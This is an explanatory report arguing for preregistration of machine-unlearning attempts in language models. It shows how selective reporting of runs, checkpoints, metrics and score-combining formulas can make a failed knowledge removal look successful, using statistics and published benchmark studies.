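# Preregistering unlearning attempts to prevent selective reporting of successes

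## What is knowledge removal, and what would registering it in advance involve?

Knowledge removal is any deliberate effort to make an AI model lack specified knowledge, such as a private person's medical history, the text of a novel or the steps for growing a dangerous virus. Most of the work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models learn by predicting the next word across huge collections of text, and users can later extract some of that text or the facts in it. A developer that attempts a removal usually wants to tell somebody, perhaps a regulator, a court or the public, that it worked. Selective reporting, in which the developer publishes only the favourable attempts, measures or tests, can make that claim misleading.

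Preregistration is one proposed remedy for selective reporting. Before starting a removal attempt, the developer would record the attempt and its planned evaluation in a registry, a public or confidential database of dated entries that nobody can later alter. After the attempt, the developer would report the result, whatever it was. The idea comes from medicine, where researchers register clinical trials before they enrol patients.

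### Why developers want a model to lack something

Research on unlearning began with privacy. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have organisations erase their personal data, and *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (2025) traces the research back to that right. Guidance from the French data protection authority, CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), applies the right to trained models as well as to datasets, unless the model is anonymous. Large language models generally aren't anonymous, because people can extract personal data from them.

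Copyright is another motive. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) mentions the newspapers that have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their articles. Safety is also a motive, because developers worry about models that can help someone with biological agents, chemical synthesis, cyberattacks or weapons design.

The motive for removing knowledge affects how much removal is enough. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, argue that for copyright it is normally enough for the model to stop reproducing the text on request. They set a higher bar for hazardous knowledge, because an attacker who has the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) may be able to recover knowledge that no longer appears in ordinary answers. Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What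 You Think*, likewise distinguish between removing information from a model and suppressing it in the model's outputs. A developer that announces a successful removal could mean either.

### Filtering and unlearning

Developers have two routes. Data filtering means taking the unwanted material out of the training data before training starts. If the filter catches everything, the model never trains on the material at all, but each new attempt costs another training run. Unlearning means changing an already trained model so that it no longer holds specified knowledge or data. It is far cheaper, so a developer can try it many times and choose among the results. (A filter that screens a chatbot's answers is a different thing, since it leaves the model as it was.)

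The simplest unlearning method is gradient ascent. While ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to make a given text more probable, gradient ascent adjusts them to make the unwanted text less probable. It follows a new path rather than retracing the original training, and Shankar and colleagues say this leaves much of the model's internal representation of the knowledge intact. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, add that gradient ascent is unstable at large scale and often damages unrelated abilities.

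Most methods therefore include some counterweight. In the general form that Xu and colleagues give, the method looks for weights that make this sum small:

J = λ₁ × (forget loss) + λ₂ × (retain loss) + γ × (distance from the original model)

The forget loss falls as the model gets worse at the unwanted material, and the retain loss falls as it gets better at the material it should keep. The last term penalises moving far from the starting point. The developer chooses λ₁, λ₂ and γ, which set the balance between these terms, and also chooses the method, the length of the run and the random seed, which fixes the chance elements of the run. A removal attempt is one run on one model with one set of these choices. Trying every combination of four values for each of λ₁, λ₂ and γ takes 64 attempts, even if the other choices stay fixed.

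### The comparison that is usually missing

Researchers use "forget set" for the material a model should lose and "retain set" for the material it should keep. The ideal comparison is a model trained from scratch, in the same way, on the retain set alone. Because training involves chance, the strict standard, called exact unlearning, requires the same probability distribution over finished models as retraining would produce. Shankar and colleagues found no method in their survey that meets this standard for large language models.

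Large models rarely have a retrained version to compare against. In *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) explain that complete retraining is infeasible because there is so much training data, and that outside auditors cannot access proprietary datasets. Xu and colleagues add that a request to remove a fact or a capability may not correspond to any known set of documents, because the model may have learned it from records nobody has identified. Nobody then knows exactly what to leave out of the retraining.

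Small experiments can compare an unlearned model with a matching model that lacks the knowledge. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (Yang, 2026) used invented facts so that such matching models were available. Even there, held-out questions showed that comparing the two models on the questions targeted by the unlearning could favour methods that kept the knowledge. Developers of large models have to rely on indirect tests, and they have many to choose from.

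### From the first trial run to the published claim

Suppose a developer wants its model to lose detailed knowledge of how to grow a certain pathogen. It begins with pilot runs, either short or on a smaller model, to see which methods and settings look promising. Engineers drop the ones that fail, often without recording the results. This is the first point at which unfavourable results can go unreported, even if nobody intends to deceive anyone. If a method failed on nine pilot models and worked on the tenth, a reader would want to know about the failures.

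The developer then applies the surviving method to the real model, probably several times with different settings and seeds. Some of these runs may leave the knowledge in place, and others may badly damage the model's general ability. If the report describes only the best run, readers cannot tell a reliable method from one that worked once. Using only one starting model can also hide failures. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) reports that many studies begin every run from a single trained model, and its image-classification experiments found that results can depend heavily on which model that is.

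Each run also produces checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at successive points in the run. An early checkpoint may still contain the knowledge, while a late one may have lost useful abilities along with it, so the developer looks for a good one in between. The developer reports only that checkpoint, so readers can't tell whether nearby checkpoints performed about as well or whether the chosen one was a lucky exception.

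The developer has the most choice in how it evaluates the model. It can ask multiple-choice questions about the pathogen, rephrase them, or try adversarial prompts. It can also run a relearning test, which briefly trains the unlearned model to see whether the removed knowledge returns unusually fast. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes little standardization in how the field measures performance, and OpenUnlearning, a testing framework that Xu and colleagues discuss, brings together 16 metrics. The tests can disagree. Attempts to recover the knowledge can reverse an apparent success, and some probes raise false alarms. A developer may therefore have a good reason to set a test aside, or it may just dislike the result. Outsiders cannot judge which unless the developer discloses the test.

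Researchers can also leave out a check that the original model knew the material. If it never did, a low score after unlearning doesn't show that unlearning removed anything. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) recommends verifying memorization first and scoring the untouched model as a baseline. An existing benchmark, MLLMU-Bench, failed the paper's memorization check.

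Finally, the developer writes its report, which might be a research paper, a document that accompanies the model's release or a letter to a regulator. The developer may leave out failed runs and tests, even if it kept careful internal records of them. If nothing worked, it may publish nothing, and another team may spend months on the same failed approach.

### The three duties

The proposal consists of three separate duties:

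1. Register the attempt. Before the run starts, the developer records the model, the method, the settings and the forget set.
2. Register its evaluation. The developer records which tests it will run, what would count as success, and the primary outcome, the one measure that will decide whether the attempt succeeded.
3. Report the result, whatever it is.

In the pathogen case, the developer might make, say, eight attempts, of which seven fail the relearning test, and publish only the eighth. If it had registered every attempt, the registry would hold eight entries and reveal the seven it didn't publish.

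Now suppose the developer makes only one attempt and plans to judge it by the relearning test. The knowledge comes back after a few minutes of training, but the published report instead features a multiple-choice test on which the model does no better than guessing. This is outcome switching, which means replacing, adding or dropping outcomes after fixing the plan, without saying so. If the registered evaluation names the relearning test as the primary outcome, anyone with access to the entry can see the swap.

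If every attempt failed and the developer published nothing, the registry would show that the attempts took place but not how they ended, so the developer must also report the results. The duties also depend on one another, because a developer that could leave attempts unregistered could meet the other two duties for its successes alone.

Xu and colleagues offer a formal rule that shows what a registered evaluation might specify in advance. An attempt passes only if the remaining knowledge is at most ε, the retained ability is at least η and the unintended change is at most κ. All three conditions must hold for every route to the knowledge, every attack and every testing date that the developer declared. A missing test leaves the claim unsupported. The developer has to declare ε, η and κ before judging success, because once the results are in, it can always find an ε large enough to let the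 model pass.

A confirmatory test checks a claim that was fixed in advance. Exploration is the looser work that suggests claims to test, and it includes most pilot runs. Preregistration leaves developers free to explore, but it stops them from presenting a lucky result as a prediction. It cannot fix a bad test. If the primary outcome is a multiple-choice score and the knowledge survives in a form that such questions miss, the developer may follow all three duties and still honestly report a false pass, meaning an evaluation result that indicates the knowledge is gone when someone could still recover it.

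### Does anyone already require this?

A search up to December 2026 found no law, technical standard or developer policy that requires developers to register unlearning attempts and their evaluations in advance and report every result. Some existing rules cover part of this.

The closest is the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers may sign as one way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Measure 5.1 lists training-data filtering among its examples of safety mitigations, but not unlearning. Under Measure 7.3, signatories describe all the safety mitigations they implemented and give the EU's AI Office all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks such as help with biological weapons. An abandoned unlearning run is not an implemented mitigation, and it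 is arguable whether its test results count as relevant to the model the developer eventually released.

The other difference is timing, since signatories owe this report by the time they put the model on the market, when the results already exist. They must set their criteria for acceptable risk earlier, in a framework they confirm at least two weeks before release, which somewhat resembles fixing a threshold in advance. But the criteria concern the risks of the model as a whole, and the timetable doesn't require signatories to set them before a particular removal attempt.

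Data protection authorities focus on the outcome for the person who asks for erasure. CNIL calls retraining the most effective response and accepts filters on the system's outputs where retraining would be disproportionate. It also recommends that developers of generative AI query the model to check whether it has memorised someone's data. Its guidance does not require anyone to register or report removal attempts. EDPB (2026), the board of EU data protection authorities, issued non-binding recommendations on erasure in general. According to *Delete and Disclose*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, organisations should verify erasure and be able to demonstrate it. A developer could do that for one successful attempt without mentioning earlier failures.

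Standards bodies have not required developers to record every unlearning attempt. In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* is a draft of voluntary evaluation practices that was open for comment until the end of March 2026. One search for an unlearning standard from the international bodies ISO, IEEE, ITU and ETSI found none. One developer's framework, described in a document hosted by the nonprofit evaluator METR (2025), includes training-data filtering as a mitigation, which is a much weaker commitment than recording every attempt. The search did not cover California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, US Federal Trade Commission orders or most other developers' policies, so any of these could contain a relevant duty.

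Researchers have recommended parts of preregistration for unlearning. Xu and colleagues want unlearning reports to declare thresholds, testing budgets and observation times in advance, and others have written general protocols for preregistering AI evaluations.

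## How does choosing among attempts make failed removal look successful?

In the pathogen case, a failed removal may pass the test by chance, perhaps because the questions covered details the model never knew well. A 5% chance of this may be tolerable for a single attempt, but the risk grows quickly when the developer makes many attempts and reports only the best one.

### The chance of at least one false pass

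Let a be the probability that a failed removal gets a false pass, and suppose a developer makes k attempts, all of which fail. The test catches each one with probability 1 − a. If the attempts are independent, so that the result of one gives no information about the others, the test catches all k with probability (1 − a)^k. The chance that at least one passes is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − a)^k

With a = 0.05, the chance that at least one failed attempt looks successful is 5% for one attempt, 23% for five, 64% for 20 and 75% for 27. A developer that made eight attempts would have a 34% chance of getting an apparent success to publish even if its method never worked.

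A published pass is also much weaker evidence when the developer selected it from many attempts. Suppose, for simplicity, that a method either always works or never does, and that a working method always passes. On a single attempt, a pass is then 20 times as likely from a working method as from a useless one (100% against 5%). If the developer took the best of 27 attempts, a pass is only 1.3 times as likely (100% against 75%). A reader who doesn't know k can't tell which case applies, because the two published reports could be identical.

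Failed removal can look successful even when the developer tests every attempt carefully and reports the best score accurately. Choosing among tests has the same effect as choosing among attempts. A developer that runs eight attempts through three tests each and reports any favourable combination has 24 chances of success rather than eight, although three tests of the same model are far from independent.

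### 27 variants before one release

The best-documented case in AI involves a public ranking rather than removal. Chatbot Arena scores models by having people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers privately tested many unreleased variants there and could publish only the best score. They counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for image tasks. Google had ten.

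Their simulation gave a family of variants an average score of 1,200 and recorded the best score as the number of variants grew. With 20 variants, the best score was about 50 points higher than it would have been without private testing. They also tried the strategy on the real site. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and the experiments used Cohere's models.

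LMArena, which operates the site, disputed the size of the effect. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected to an earlier estimate of more than 100 points because it depended on how widely the simulated scores were spread, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. LMArena estimated an effect of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink towards zero as new votes arrived. It added that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so ordinary noise could explain the difference in their scores.

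That last point is correct, but it doesn't solve the problem. The copies were the same model, so the 17-point gap had to be noise, and a developer that published only the higher score would have benefited from it. The two sides disagree about how large that benefit is, and LMArena's lower figure comes from a setting with thousands of votes per model.

*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note setting out the operator's case, makes the more useful objection that variants can differ in quality as well as luck, and that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. Only the luck inflates the score. Removal attempts can also differ in both ways. If a developer makes 27 attempts and releases the one model that really lost the knowledge, it can truthfully say that the model lacks the knowledge. It would still be misleading to say that its method removes knowledge, since the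 method failed 26 times.

Fresh data can separate luck from quality, because a lucky model tends to do worse the second time. Under Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), developers may still test several unreleased variants in private and withdraw them, but a variant they later release keeps a "preliminary" score until enough new votes arrive. The losing variants stay hidden, whereas Singh and colleagues had gone further, asking for permanent publication of every result, including those of private variants, and a public limit on how many variants a developer may test at once.

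Retesting on fresh questions would help with removal claims too, but it would only catch attempts that passed by luck. An attempt that merely taught the model to do badly on multiple-choice questions would pass a new set of them just as easily. The more attempts a developer makes, the more likely one is to pass because of such a gap in the test, and the developer will then pick that one as its best.

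Llama 4 involved a second kind of selection. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. A developer could likewise use one checkpoint to show that the pathogen knowledge is gone and another to show that the model is still good at biology.

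### When the attempts resemble one another

The 75% figure for 27 attempts assumes the attempts are independent, which is unrealistic. Attempts on the same model share a starting point, a forget set and usually the test questions, and many share a method. In the extreme case, 27 identical models answering the same questions would all pass or all fail, so the risk would stay at 5%. Real attempts fall somewhere between these two cases.

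Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, work out what happens in between. They model a developer that privately scores k sibling models, submits the best and claims to beat a fixed competitor. In their model, each sibling's score is the sum of four parts:

- its true ability
- the difficulty of the questions, which affects every model alike
- a component that all the siblings share
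- noise that belongs to that sibling alone

When attempts are scored on the same questions, the difficulty of those questions affects all their scores and cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Choosing the attempt with the highest score therefore favours the one whose own random noise happened to raise its score most. The more of their variation the attempts share, the more correlated their scores are, and the less choosing the best one raises the reported score.

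The calculation extends the simple formula to siblings whose margins share a common part, G. Once G is fixed, the siblings' remaining noise is independent, so the chance that at least one clears the bar is 1 − (1 − a(G))^k, where a(G) is the chance that a single sibling clears it for that value of G. Averaging over G gives the overall chance. Yang and Chen assume that every sibling is exactly as good as the competitor, because luck is most likely to create a false advantage in that case.

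The table shows their results for 27 variants that each have a correlation of 0.5 with the competitor. The third column gives the margin, in standard errors, that the best variant needs to keep the overall risk at 5%. The last column applies their formula to a developer who ignores the selection and uses the single-test threshold of 1.645.

| Correlation between variants | Equivalent number of independent tries | Threshold needed | Chance of a false pass at the ordinary threshold |
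|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 2.90 | 75% |
| 0.42 | 18.5 | 2.77 | 43% |
| 0.56 | 14.0 | 2.68 | 35% |
| 0.71 | 9.2 | 2.54 | 26% |
| 0.86 | 4.8 | 2.31 | 17% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.645 | 5% |

Testing 27 related variants requires the same threshold as testing somewhere between 5 and 19 independent ones. Even at a correlation of 0.86, the chance of a false pass is more than three times the chance for a single test.

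It is hard to say which row applies to removal attempts. Yang and Chen measured correlations in 12 public families of sibling models and in six groups they trained themselves, and found that the correlation depends on the score. In one group of five models, it was 0.90 when they pooled all the questions, but only 0.46 on the score that would decide the ranking, an equal average of a large general-knowledge test and a much smaller set of maths problems. The maths problems contributed 91% of the noise in that average, and the siblings often disagreed on them. When the researchers resampled whole subjects in the large test instead of single questions, the correlation rose to 0.92.

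A removal claim could have the same problem. The attempts might behave almost identically in ordinary conversation but differ a good deal on the short relearning test that decides whether they pass, so the correlation that matters is between their results on that test. None of these models had undergone unlearning, though, and unlearning results may vary more or less between runs than the results of ordinary training.

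The site in the Meta case is probably close to the top row. Yang and Chen analyzed public voting data and found almost no correlation between the scores of models from the same developer, partly because each model's score comes from different votes. Each extra hidden variant therefore calls for the largest correction there.

### How many hidden tries could a claim survive?

An outside auditor usually knows neither k nor the correlation, so Yang and Chen ask how many hidden tries a published claim could withstand. For each assumed minimum correlation, their sensitivity curve gives the largest k at which luck would produce a margin as big as the published one no more than 5% of the time.

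Suppose the curve's value is 17 at a correlation of 0.56. The claim then holds if the developer tried up to 17 variants and every pair of them had a correlation of at least 0.56. It would not hold for 27. The curve gives no estimate of how many variants the developer tried.

The assumption has to concern the least similar pair, because an average can hide an outlier. In a family of 20 near-copies and one quite different model, the average correlation would be high, but the different model would still give the developer another real chance at a lucky score.

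Yang and Chen applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models on fixed sets of questions. The top model's lead was 2.61 standard errors, well above the ordinary threshold. In the basic calculation, the claim held for up to 13 tries at a correlation of 0.42, 17 at 0.56 and 30 at 0.71. Selection can also distort the estimates that go into the calculation, and allowing for this reduced the limit of 17 tries to eight. To hold for 27 tries, the claim needed a minimum correlation of about 0.85, but the highest minimum in the 12 public families was 0.79. Whether the top model's lead is convincing therefore depends on how many tries its developer made, which only the developer could know.

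Most of the other claims on that leaderboard were weak even before accounting for selection. Yang and Chen audited 394 cases in which a model ranked just above one from another developer. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, and only three leads passed the ordinary threshold. Under their model, assuming 27 tries and a correlation of 0.56, two of those three were no longer supported. The third fell outside the range where the model applies, although a simpler correction still supported it. An auditor of a removal claim should likewise check whether the test was large enough to show anything before considering hidden attempts.

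The method covers any choice among a fixed set of candidates, but not candidates that the developer created in response to the benchmark's results. This limit matters a great deal for unlearning, because engineers often look at the test scores, adjust the balance between forgetting and retaining, and run the method again. Later attempts are then tuned to the test, so counting them may understate the problem. The model also assumes that the margins follow a normal distribution. A claim that fails the audit may still be true, and the failure is not evidence that the developer hid anything.

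### What an auditor could do with the count

An auditor who knows the number of attempts, k, can set a stricter standard. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk by k. To keep the overall risk at 5% across 27 attempts, each attempt has to pass a test with a false-pass rate of about 0.19%. This works however correlated the attempts are, though it is stricter than necessary when they are very similar. Without k, the auditor can only make conditional statements, such as "this result is convincing if there were no more than eight attempts".

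Seeing the results of every attempt is better still. With a false-pass rate of 5%, 27 failed removals produce 1.35 passes on average. One pass is therefore about what a useless method would produce, but 20 would be strong evidence of a real effect unless the attempts were nearly identical. The auditor could also measure the correlation between attempts instead of assuming the worst, which usually permits a less strict correction, or retest the selected attempt on questions that weren't used to choose it.

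Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboard operators ask developers for the number of candidates and a record of how they fixed the set before seeing benchmark results. The number alone isn't enough, because a developer could report 27 candidates even if it designed the last ten in response to the scores of the first 17. Registering each removal attempt before it starts would produce this kind of dated record.

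### When passing means finding no difference

Developers often test removal by comparing the unlearned model with one that never had the knowledge, and they count the removal as successful if the test finds no difference. A small or noisy test makes that result more likely. Such a test would make it harder to move up a leaderboard, where a developer has to show that its model is better than another.

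*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used benchmark of this kind, with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. The researchers train a model on all 200, try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them, and compare it with a reference model trained only on the rest. For each question about a forgotten author, they divide the average probability that a model gives to several wrong answers by the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the right one. A low ratio suggests that the model has learned the answer.

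They then compare the two models' ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Its statistic, D, is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If 50% of one model's ratios fall below some cut-off and only 30% of the other's do, D is at least 0.2. The test converts D into a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Maini and colleagues call this p-value "forget quality", take a high value as a sign of strong forgetting, and use the conventional threshold of 0.05.

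The p-value depends on the number of questions, n, as well as on the gap. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026), a paper on unlearning in generative models, gives this approximation:

forget quality ≈ 2 × exp(−n × D²)

Suppose an unlearned model differs from the reference model by D = 0.2. The benchmark's three sizes of forget set would give these results:

| Authors to forget | Questions | Forget quality | Result at 0.05 |
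|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 0.40 | Pass |
| 10 | 200 | 0.0007 | Fail |
| 20 | 400 | 0.0000002 | Fail |

The gap between the models is the same in every row. With 40 questions, the model fails only if the gap exceeds about 0.30, while with 400 questions a gap of 0.10 is enough. A forget quality of 0.40 therefore doesn't show that the models are alike, because 40 questions may be too few to detect a difference between them.

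The 0.05 threshold limits how often the test rejects a removal that really worked, to about one time in 20. It doesn't cap the rate of false passes, a, which is the chance that the test misses a real difference. Researchers often plan experiments to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect they care about. A removal test with that detection rate would have a = 0.20, so five independent failed attempts would have a 67% chance of producing at least one pass, and 20 would have a 99% chance. One remedy is to name an equivalence margin in advance, meaning the largest difference that still counts as removal, and to require evidence that the real difference is smaller.

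However, a small test does not guarantee a pass. Maini and colleagues tried four unlearning methods on two models, and all of them failed with the 40-question forget set. On one of the models, every p-value was below 0.001, which means a gap of more than 0.43 by the approximation above. Some runs with larger forget sets reached high forget quality, but those models had become unusable for other purposes.

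Scores that fall short of a pass can still give a false impression of progress. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, used gradient ascent to make a model forget two of the invented authors. They report forget quality as a base-10 logarithm, where 0 is perfect and about −1.3 is needed to pass. The score improved greatly, from −20.73 to −5.03, but when asked about one of the authors, the model still reproduced answers from the forget set word for word. The benchmark scores a paraphrase of each right answer, and the model had become less likely to produce the paraphrases while keeping the original wording. It scored far worse when tested on the original answers.

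A developer comparing a dozen attempts by forget quality could easily have picked this one as the most promising. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) notes that the reference model required for this score is unavailable in real-world removal. The developer would therefore also have to choose, after seeing the results, what to compare the model with instead.

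## How far do removal results depend on the run, the measure and the attack?

A developer can benefit from reporting only the best attempt or the most favorable test because unlearning results differ between attempts and between tests, often by wide margins. Some tests also make a good removal look like a failure.

### Differences between runs

*On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* reports the largest experiment on repeated runs. The researchers trained the same small image classifier 75 times, changing only the random seed. They then ran each unlearning method ten times on each model, for a total of 750 attempts per method for every class of images they tried to remove. Image classifiers are much simpler than chatbots, but they need little enough compute to allow this many repeats.

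The results can vary for two reasons. The starting models differ from one another, and reruns on the same starting model differ too. If σ²_train is the variance between starting models and σ²_unlearn the variance between reruns, then an average over I starting models with J reruns each has this variance:

(1/I) × (σ²_train + σ²_unlearn / J)

Since J divides only the second term, more reruns on one model don't reduce the first. UNSIR, for example, uses specially made noise to disrupt what a classifier has learned about a class. When the researchers used it to remove a whole class, accuracy on that class had an average variance of 38.6 between starting models and 22.9 between reruns, in squared percentage points. Ten reruns on a single starting model therefore give a standard error of about 6.4 percentage points. One run on each of ten starting models takes the same number of unlearning runs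 and gives a standard error of about 2.5 points.

The usual single-model design is especially misleading for deterministic methods, which look perfectly consistent because they give the same result every time they start from the same model. One such method is selective synaptic dampening, which shrinks the weights that matter much more for the forget set than for everything else. The researchers corrected an error in its public code. The corrected version gave identical results on every rerun, but its accuracy on the removed class varied between starting models with a standard deviation of roughly 21 points. The original code varied by less than half a point. The comparison is a little unfair because the researchers didn't retune the method's settings after fixing the error. Still, a developer that tried both versions could have chosen between two very different sets of results and reported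 either under the same method's name.

Results sometimes vary more between reruns than between starting models. The results of Random Labels, which retrains a model with wrong labels on the unwanted images, hardly varied when it removed a whole class. When it removed a narrower subclass, the variance was 43.4 between reruns and only 7.2 between starting models.

A developer has one large model to release and can't train it 75 times, so it can't choose among starting models at that stage. Differences between starting models matter when it uses a pilot run or someone else's paper to predict what a method will do to its own model. On the real model, it can choose among reruns of the method, and for UNSIR these had a standard deviation of nearly five points.

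There is much less evidence for language models. The same researchers trained five copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on TOFU's invented authors and ran each unlearning method once per copy, using the smallest forget set. With gradient ascent, the scores covered nearly the whole possible range. With only one run per copy, we can't tell whether the starting model or the unlearning run caused this spread, and forget quality is noisy when measured on only 40 questions. A bigger test would be practical, since training each new copy took about ten minutes.

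### Testing the measures themselves

After finishing its runs, a developer still has to choose how to score them. To find out which measures are reliable, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, tested 12 of them on models already known to have or lack certain facts. They trained 30 models on facts about 20 of TOFU's invented authors and 30 on similar material without those facts. Within each group, they varied the form of the training text, the learning rate and the length of training so that a measure couldn't succeed by responding to an irrelevant detail.

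The faithfulness score is the chance that a measure ranks a randomly chosen model with the knowledge above a randomly chosen model without it. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect. ROUGE, a common measure that counts the words an answer shares with the correct one, scored 0.79, so it put about one pair in five in the wrong order.

The researchers then took roughly 400 unlearned models and checked whether each measure's verdict survived two changes to the model. One was quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory and shouldn't bring knowledge back. The other was a relearning test, in which they trained the model once through the forget set. Any model will learn something from this, so they compared the unlearned model with one that had never seen the material:

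r = (gain of the model that never had the knowledge) / (gain of the unlearned model)

If the first model's score rises by 0.2 and the second's by 0.4, r is 0.5, which suggests that the unlearned model still held some of the knowledge when the measure indicated it was gone. The researchers capped r at 1. They excluded models that had lost more than a fifth of their usefulness and models whose unlearning had not counted as successful on that measure.

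| Measure | What it looks at | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | How little of an answer the model must see before it can complete the rest | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Truth ratio | Probability of wrong answers against a paraphrase of the right one | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| ROUGE | Words shared with the right answer | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Paraphrased probability | Probability of a paraphrase of the right answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 |

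No measure did well on everything. The truth ratio, the basis of TOFU's forget quality, was the best at distinguishing the two groups of models but one of the worst at predicting relearning. Paraphrased probability did poorly at the first task and well at the second. Extraction strength had the best overall score, which is a reason for a developer who wants a single measure for a similar model to choose it.

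That advice may not carry over to other kinds of model. *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) assessed 13 measures in a similar way on a model that handles both images and text. ROUGE came eighth of 12 in the earlier study, with a relearning score of 0.48, but a version of it came second in this one, with a score of 0.96. A developer could cite the later study to justify using ROUGE, or the earlier one to justify leaving it out.

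### Combining the scores

Most evaluations combine several measures into one score, and how they combine them can determine which method ranks first. Dorna and colleagues compared eight unlearning methods on how much the model forgot, how useful it remained, and privacy. Their privacy score used membership inference, an attack that guesses whether a given text was in the training data. The score was high when the attack got the same results on the unlearned model as on one that was never trained on the text. Too much forgetting lowers this score, because unusually poor performance on a text is a sign that it was removed.

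They combined the three scores with a harmonic mean, which stays low if any one score is low. They also ranked the same models without the privacy score. The last column below gives a third option, the ordinary average of their three published scores.

| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Usefulness | Rank, harmonic mean of all three | Rank without privacy | Rank, ordinary average of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
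| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | joint 4 | 2 | 3 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 8 | 1 | 2 |

GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, ranks last, first or second depending on the formula used to combine the scores, even though the models and their individual scores stay the same. Each ranking can be justified. Someone who has asked for their medical history to be erased has reason to care whether an attacker can detect that it was once there, while a developer removing knowledge about pathogens may not. A developer can therefore pick the formula after seeing the scores and still give a good reason for the choice.

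Chen and colleagues used ordinary averages to compare ten methods on MLLMU-Bench, and two tied for first place with 0.647. One of them, gradient difference (the same idea as GradDiff), would fall to fifth under a harmonic mean. A bigger problem is that the original model scored 0.622 before any unlearning, which beats three of the ten methods and is only 0.025 below the winners. This is partly because the average also rewards usefulness and resistance to attack, and the untouched model did well on both. But even its score for forgetting was 0.687, against 0.696 for a model never trained on the material. MLLMU-Bench is the benchmark that failed the memorization check described earlier. A developer that left out the untouched model's score could present 0.647 as an achievement.

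### What the usual scores miss

Individual answers help explain how a measure can go wrong. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, asked an unlearned model in which language one of TOFU's invented authors writes. Before unlearning, the model had replied that she typically writes in English to reach a global audience. Afterwards it replied, "She mainly writes in English." The ROUGE score fell from 1.00 to 0.20 and the probability of the original reply from 0.98 to 0.06. Both drops suggest that unlearning worked, but the model still named the same language. In another example, gradient ascent left a model repeating the word "always", and it scored zero, the best possible result, on all three standard measures.

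According to Li and colleagues, the first failure occurs because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one, so when unlearning makes the original sentence less likely, other sentences must become more likely. The largest gains tend to go to sentences that were already likely under the model, and many of these are rewordings of the same fact.

Multiple-choice tests hide similar differences. Most research on removing hazardous knowledge uses WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, applied 12 unlearning methods to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They scored the biology questions both by which option the model chose and by how it answered in its own words. A second model judged whether the correct answer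 followed from the written response.

Two popular methods scored almost the same on the multiple-choice version, where guessing would give 25%. Negative preference optimization (NPO), a gentler relative of gradient ascent, left the model with 28% accuracy, and representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which scrambles the model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text, left it with 27%. In free-form answers, the original model was right 70% of the time, the RMU model 16% and the NPO model 2%. The lower figure doesn't make NPO the better method, because the NPO model produced a meaningless string of repeated characters when asked one of these questions, and it was much worse than the RMU model at following instructions and solving maths problems. The multiple-choice scores didn't show that the RMU model retained some of the knowledge or that the NPO model was widely damaged.

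Free-form scoring depends on the judge, so the researchers tried three. The methods ranked in nearly the same order under each judge, but their figures varied. ELM, which trains the model to respond like a novice, kept 38% under the first judge, 40% under the second and 31% under the third.

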